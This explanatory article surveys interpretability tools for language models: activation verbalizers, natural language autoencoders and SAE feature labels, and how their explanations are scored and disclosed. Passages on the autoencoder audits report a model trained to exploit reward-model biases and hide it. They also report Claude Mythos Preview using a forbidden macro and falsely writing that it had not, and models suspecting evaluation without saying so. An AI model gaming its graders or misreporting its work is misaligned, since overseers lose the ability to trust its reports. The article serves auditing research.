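Even a true explanation is of little use if it only repeats the text the target model was reading, since whoever runs the model already has that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier kinds of verbalizer for this problem. Patchscopes inserts a single state into a model without further training. LIT trains a model to answer questions about the states at all the tokens of a text.

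On simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, LIT answered 64% correctly with Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. Llama also answered 64% correctly when given only the text and the question. Ministral 8B answered 68% correctly from the text and question alone, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. Good results on such questions are therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has obtained any information from the target model's internals.

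Li and colleagues then invented people with made-up attributes and trained a target model on their biographies, which contained facts absent from the verbalizer's training. Both methods scored zero on every attribute. The verbalizers may be unable to report such facts, but the target may also not have retrieved the attributes yet, since the states came from the first half of its layers.

The reverse experiment, in which the verbalizer had been trained on facts about the invented people and the target had not, is harder to dismiss. An accurate verbalizer should have found none of these facts in the target's activations, but LIT named the favourite food correctly 45% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the verbalizer also seems to have identified many of the names and answered from what it had learned in training.

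A natural language autoencoder reads a single activation without being given a question, which is probably an advantage because a question might suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained their verbalizer to answer questions, rewording a question could change its score by ten percentage points, and it sometimes confidently made up answers. But the verbalizer is a full language model with its own knowledge, and the researchers acknowledge that a model given the whole text would probably also do well on their tests of informativeness.

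The same doubt applies to the autoencoder's most impressive result. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents then had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, while SAE features did not reliably help. The choice of layer mattered, since explanations from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward models behind them.

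The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about these biases. Some of its mentions of them may have come from what it had already learned rather than from the activations it was reading. This may not matter to an auditor, because the altered model has the same knowledge either way, but it does matter to anyone who cites the explanation as evidence of what the model was representing at a particular token.

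### Models that explain one feature

Two projects from 2026 trained models to explain single SAE features, whose activations researchers can measure. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder direction into an explainer model, which first learns to reproduce labels from Neuronpedia. The explainer then writes several candidate explanations for each new feature. A second model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers run these texts through the target model. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. The explainer learns to prefer the best candidates to plausible ones that score lower, and the process repeats with new candidates.

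Unlike the autoencoder's reward, this reward depends on how the feature behaves. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, 46% of texts written from the new explanations activated the feature, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's standard labels and 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One standard label described a feature as coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about HTML written from that label did not activate the feature. For the same feature, the trained explainer identified the programming language Dart, and a sentence written from its explanation reached an activation of 135.5, above the maximum of 80.6 on Neuronpedia.

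An explanation can score highly if just one text generated from it strongly activates the feature. The reward therefore favours overly narrow explanations, as tests on generated text generally do. Most of the comparison tests also use generated text, so they could miss this fault.

The output scores are more persuasive because the training reward did not measure output. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, a judge matches explanations to texts generated with the feature turned up. In the same layer, the new explanations passed 71% of the time, compared with 63% for the best labels from passages. After the same correction for guessing as before, the rates are about 57% and about 45%.

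*SAEVerbalizer* trains its model only on Neuronpedia labels, up to 48,000 of them, which a language model had selected for quality. The trained model is given a feature's decoder direction but no passages. Explanations from the best version, a trained Gemma 3 27B, agreed with the Neuronpedia label for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. Before training, the same model's explanations agreed for at most 2.5%, so training evidently taught it to extract some information from the direction. Given the directions for love and coffee together, it wrote "love of coffee". Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers, as low as 4%.

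An explanation's agreement with a feature's existing label doesn't establish that the explanation is correct, as the paper acknowledges. The tests covered only features with good labels and coherent passages, which are easier to explain than a random sample. When the explanation and the label disagree, the label may be wrong. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model wrote "forever", the token on which the feature activates most strongly in all of its top passages.

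Another problem is that the model is given only a feature's output side but is trained on labels that mostly describe the feature's inputs. For a feature such as "primary", whose inputs and effects differ, the model could easily get the inputs wrong, and it has not been trained to describe the effects.

### Labels from a verbalizer, and examples instead of labels

Neuronpedia has also tried giving a feature's direction to the verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder. Neuronpedia's developers rightly call this unscientific, since the verbalizer learned to describe whole states and a single direction is only one component of a state. A variant avoids this problem by having the verbalizer describe the model's state at the token where the feature is most active in each of its top five passages, then asking another model what the descriptions have in common.

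In a small trial on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, labels from this variant scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. Ordinary labels written from the same number of passages did no better, although EleutherAI's labels had median scores of about 0.75 on these tests. The trial therefore can't show which method is better. Its test passages ranked sixth to fifteenth by activation strength for each feature, and some were unrelated to the top five. The verbalizer's descriptions also made the labels focus more on grammar, such as phrases that need completing. This may have happened because Claude had to concentrate on what would come next during the warm start.

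A model could instead write example texts rather than a description, and anyone could check them by running the target model on them. For a feature, the test is whether the text activates it, as He and colleagues did in training. For a whole state, one could compare the original state with the one the new text produces. This comparison would not need a reconstructor, so two models could not develop a private code. Invented quotations would also do no harm, because nobody would read the examples as statements about the original text.

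But people still have to interpret the examples. Five texts that produce nearly the same state would identify that state well without describing what it does, so someone would have to work out what the texts have in common. GPT-4 had the same task with the passages that most strongly activated GPT-2's neurons.

### What Anthropic uses them for

Verbalizers take a lot of compute to run. At about 500 tokens of explanation per state, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for anything much longer. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement published on 3 December, that Anthropic has a growing need for tools that inspect a model's internal states. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output and written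 reasoning may reveal less about what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

By May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used their autoencoders in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In later audits, they planned to check whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. In the December statement, Lindsey says the interpretability team's current priorities include monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words. Lindsey also considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read internal states directly.

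## How generated explanations are labelled and disclosed

OpenAI, Neuronpedia and Anthropic have all warned readers that the explanations they publish can be wrong. The warnings differ in how specific they are and in whether they appear beside the explanation or somewhere most readers won't look. Their position matters because people copy explanations into papers and audits, usually without the surrounding text.

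### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI called its explanations of GPT-2 neurons "imperfect" in the second sentence of its 2023 announcement. It published a score for each explanation and acknowledged that most scored poorly. It also described the highest-scoring explanations carefully, naming GPT-4 as the scorer and claiming nothing about weak activations.

The announcement lists several limitations. OpenAI also released its explanations, scores and code, which let other researchers look for faults it hadn't noticed. Huang and colleagues later found that the score rarely dropped when an explanation was too broad, a limitation the announcement doesn't list. Chen showed that a rule that ignored the explanations got higher scores on average.

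### A page on Neuronpedia

On Neuronpedia, feature 15291 of an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B has the explanation "concepts related to the interpretation and understanding of machine learning models". The page lists the method (oai_token-act-pair) and the explainer (gpt-4o-mini) next to the explanation, with a note that a bot triggered the run. It also gives the layer, the SAE, the source of the examples (24,576 passages of 128 tokens from SlimPajama) and the share of tokens on which the feature fires, 0.012%. A visitor can tell that a language model wrote the explanation and roughly how. The page has no score, no date for the explanation and no warning that it may be wrong.

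The tokens that the feature promotes most give some reason to doubt the label. Nearly all are forms of "explain", so the feature may concern explanations in general and not only those of machine learning models. Visitors can test this by typing in text and seeing whether the feature fires, according to *SAE Features*, a Neuronpedia guide for users. They can also vote on explanations and add their own, so people wrote some of the labels on the site. Only some labels have a score, which visitors can click to see how it was calculated.

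The site's pages on individual methods contain much of what a specialist would want. According to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, the label above came from a version of OpenAI's 2023 method with its default prompts. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* gives the formula and sampling for EleutherAI's fuzzing test, one of the scores. The score is balanced accuracy with random negatives, so it seldom exposes a label that is too broad.

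To interpret such a score, a reader also needs to know how often the feature fires. Suppose the label of feature 15291 scored 90, and the scorer was right 90% of the time whether or not the feature fired. Someone using the label on a million tokens would then correctly predict 108 of about 120 firings, but would also predict about 100,000 firings that did not happen. The site publishes both numbers needed for this calculation, but a visitor who sees only "90" will probably think the label is very good.

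The method pages also show how much a label depends on the explainer. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* describes giving the explainer the peak token, 24 tokens around the highest activation and ten tokens that the feature promotes. For one feature of Gemma-2-2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "con" and GPT-4.1 nano wrote "science/tech". Both labels are shown with a passage about a study population that was "non-consecutively included", so one explainer apparently described a word fragment and the other the subject of the text. A label by OpenAI's o3 for another feature begins "3 – TOP_POSITIVE_LOGITS mostly photography terms", which looks like part of the model's working notes and evidently went online without anyone reading it first.

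Labels also change. Neuronpedia introduced this method to solve problems with an existing one, and its *fall update* announces a refresh of the labels for Gemma Scope, a widely used set of SAEs. A paper that quotes a label without a date may quote one the site no longer shows. Some pages identify the exact version of the explainer, which is more precise than a name like "gpt-4o-mini". For one feature, Neuronpedia lists claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 and the user who requested the label.

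Neuronpedia gave a much more direct warning when it added natural language autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a newsletter for the site's users, Lin and Chanin (2026) made "confabulation" the word of the day and said the explanations could be incorrect. They gave no error rate and referred readers to the limitations section of Anthropic's paper. They also introduced the method as a way to read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English".

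### Anchors in the appendix, names in the tables

Tatsat and Shater's May 2026 paper describes a monitor that predicts when an AI agent needs a tool. In an appendix, they caution that the feature labels are "brief interpretability anchors" and not definitive names. The tables in the main text list phrases such as "password formats and examples" under the heading "Label".

The paper's argument relies heavily on the labels. A monitor that read the model's raw activations predicted whether a tool was needed more accurately than the SAE version, at 81.0% against 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B and 81.8% against 75.3% for GPT-OSS 20B. Tatsat and Shater prefer the SAE version because an auditor can trace its warnings to particular features and inspect what they represent. If the labels are wrong, the auditor has a less accurate monitor and a misleading account of its warnings.

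They also conclude from the labels that the strongest features for predicting risky actions emphasise authentication, accounts and credentials, and suggest that the monitor is picking up on the likely consequences of an action. All five labels listed for Gemma concern passwords or accounts, but only one of the five for GPT-OSS does. GPT-OSS's other labels include "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". The paper states in its main text that a language model wrote the labels, and its appendix describes a step that compares each label with the feature's strongest examples. But it doesn't name that model or give the labels any scores.

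### Anthropic's paper and its announcement

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic published a technical paper on natural language autoencoders and an announcement for the general public. In the paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the explanations "read as plausible interpretations of model internals". The announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and describes the method as one that "does speak for itself".

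The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and the announcement also describe the same evidence differently. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. The paper says the explanations "suggest" the model was reasoning about a grader and trying to mislead it, while the announcement says they "revealed" that Claude was thinking about how to avoid detection.

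A larger difference concerns how often Claude suspects a test. The announcement reports that the explanations indicate such awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure is not calibrated and is suitable only for comparisons. They counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled explanations referred to an evaluation, and they call that rule arbitrary. If such references occurred independently, a rate of 26% would mean that about 0.6% of explanations contained one:

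1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

The same model would have scored about 6% with ten explanations per transcript and about 95% with 500. The references probably cluster in certain transcripts, so the score would change less in practice, but it still depends heavily on the number of explanations sampled.

The announcement follows the paper's recommendation to use the measure for comparison, and reports a rate below 1% on real conversations. But ordinary coding work is the closest comparison for a coding benchmark, and there the paper found a rate of 4%. Both transcripts behind that figure were about designing evaluations, so the 26% still stands out. Including the 4% would have shown the size of the gap more fairly.

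Šekrst and Geld complain that the announcement lacks the paper's care, and that people without a technical background read only announcements. They cite press reports in which GIGAZINE said the method converts AI models' thoughts into language and 36Kr said it reveals the models' actual thoughts. They worry that a regulator who read such reports might treat an explanation as testimony, or the absence of one as proof of innocence. The second mistake would be at least as dangerous, because the explanations sometimes missed suspicions that Claude had stated outright.

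In its announcement, Anthropic says that explanations can be wrong, calls this "the most important limitation", and shows an invented quotation about a white jacket. It warns that claims about Claude's reasoning may be wrong in the same way and are harder to check. It also says it reads the explanations for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. These disclosures come near the end, after the examples. They include no error rates and say only that the explanations "sometimes" invent details, whereas the paper reports false claims about the text "at a substantial rate".

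The paper also makes stronger claims than Šekrst and Geld suggest. Its abstract refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", although a later section calls the model's true belief unobservable. A journalist could have written much the same story from the abstract alone.

### Labels in system cards

A label can have more serious consequences in a system card, the document in which a company reports a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic lists SAE features among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, and discusses features for "transgressive action" in the section of the Claude Mythos Preview card on the model's internals.

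*White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that feature 96697, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", fired on words like "dishonest" as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. The label may correctly describe the text on which the feature fires. In a report on a model's safety, though, readers could easily take it as a claim that the model felt guilty, or at least knew that it was doing something wrong. The feature's firing on the word "dishonest" doesn't show which reading is correct.

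The card's assessment of the model's welfare raises the same problem. A companion summary, *Section 5*, describes features called "fake-smiles" and "hidden-struggle" that fired when the model wrote about not wanting to perform emotions it didn't feel. That text is about faking emotions, so a feature that only responds to the subject would fire on it too. The card gives descriptions and feature numbers for these groups, so readers can at least tell which features it means. It would be useful to know whether a person or a language model wrote each description, and more useful to know whether the description is meant to cover the text, the model's behaviour or the model's state.

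*White-Box Interpretability* also reports a caution that the system that turns activations into sentences "may confabulate", although repeated mentions of a concept count as solid evidence. The autoencoder paper found that repetition does make a claim about the text more likely to be true, but nobody has shown the same for claims about what a model feels or intends.

### A record for one label

The failures described so far suggest that readers need to know eight things about a label. The table lists them with a reason for each and, as an example, shows the entries for "Olympic athletes", a Neuronpedia label that Karne tested on one sentence in several languages.

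| Field | Why readers need it | Entry for "Olympic athletes" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact unit | The same number can refer to different features | Gemma-3-27B, layer 40, Gemma Scope 2 SAE with 16,384 features, feature 4327 |
| Evidence shown to the explainer | The explainer can't account for text it never saw | The feature's top-activating passages; number not given |
| Explainer and date | Another model, or a later run, may write a different label | Claude Sonnet; date not given |
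| Claim | A feature's inputs and its effects can differ | Input claim: fires on text about Olympic athletes |
| Grade of support | A label can sound right without anyone having tested it | Untested, apart from one sentence |
| Metric and sampling | The choice of test passages can make a bad label score well | No score given |
| Range of text tested | A label may hold only for text like its examples | One sentence in English, Russian and Serbian |
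| Known failures | Users can avoid mistakes that someone has already found | Missed the sentence in Serbian Cyrillic but not in Serbian Latin |

Even this short record changes how a reader would use the label. A reader would have some reason to expect the feature to miss mentions of Olympic athletes in Cyrillic, and no reason to trust it to find every mention elsewhere. Karne chose features that had already fired on the English and Russian versions, so those two successes are not independent evidence for the label. The label also fits the sentence only loosely, because the sentence is about a visually impaired skier, who would normally compete in the Paralympics. The record should name the explainer because Gemini Flash Lite gave the same feature a different label, "Olympic athletes and comebacks".

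The first field matters because features in different SAEs can have the same number. Tatsat and Shater's table for Gemma, for example, lists feature 10,969 in both layer 40 and layer 53, so someone given only the number could easily look up the wrong one.

Publishers could fill in most of the record with very little effort, because the software that writes a label already has the unit, the examples, the explainer's name and the date. Neuronpedia publishes its feature data in machine-readable form, so a monitoring tool could reject untested labels. Known failures are harder to record because someone has to collect them after publication. The comment section on each feature page would be an obvious place to start.

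An explanation from a natural language autoencoder needs a slightly different record, since it describes the model's state at one token and layer. Šekrst and Geld would divide the explanation into two fields, one that identifies the state and one that describes what the state does. They would mark the second as a hypothesis until it had passed an intervention test, so that readers would not assume a good reconstruction score supports both.

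They also want publishers to report how often the checkable claims are false, and to treat that rate as the minimum error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. Reporting the rate is easy to accept, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already measure it. Treating it as a minimum is less secure, because nobody has been able to measure the error rate of claims about reasoning, which could be higher or lower than the rate for claims about the text.

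### Marks short enough to copy

One objection is that hardly anyone will read eight fields. Tatsat and Shater's caveat was only one sentence long, and a reader who went straight to their tables would still have missed it. Changing the heading from "Label" to "Untested label" would probably have alerted that reader, whereas a longer appendix would not have.

Several publishers already use marks of about this length. When Paulo and colleagues show the features active in a sample sentence, they print each explanation's detection and fuzzing scores beside it. Lin and Chanin rate their three experimental methods for scoring labels "Works Poorly", "Works Okay" and "Works Okay+". They also state at the start of their newsletter that people wrote it without AI, and they dropped its AI-generated podcast partly because listeners were confused about what it was.

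People can copy a mark together with the label. "Olympic athletes (untested)" is only slightly longer than "Olympic athletes", and anyone who removes the extra word has to do so deliberately. The mark should appear on every untested label, because readers may otherwise assume that unmarked labels have passed a test. If nearly all labels carry the mark, people may stop noticing it, but they would at least have seen that most published labels are untested.

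Marks for success are riskier, as a recent mathematical paper on SAE features illustrates. *When can an interpretability claim be trusted* (Tajfar and Tajfar, 2026) puts a tick beside each result that an independent reviewer had confirmed and an open circle beside eight statements with unresolved points. This shows clearly what remains open, but the reviewer was an AI agent, and no human mathematician other than the two authors had checked the proofs. The paper discloses this in its statement on AI use, but someone who saw only the ticks would not know it.

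The word "tested" beside a feature label would have the same weakness. It could mean that the label had passed an intervention on one prompt, which is little evidence of when the feature fires, or that it had helped distinguish passages that activate the feature from random English ones. A mark for success should therefore state both the claim and the test, as in "fires on Olympic athletes: tested on English news, with near misses", which is still short enough for a table.

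Marking labels as "tested" or "untested" also requires a cut-off score, and small changes can push a feature across it. In one of Tajfar and Tajfar's experiments, small SAEs trained from three different random starting points had to recover known features. About 55% of the features counted as recovered in some runs but not in others, while the average match score changed by no more than 0.0054. Labels with scores near a cut-off could switch marks just as easily, so the score should appear beside the mark.
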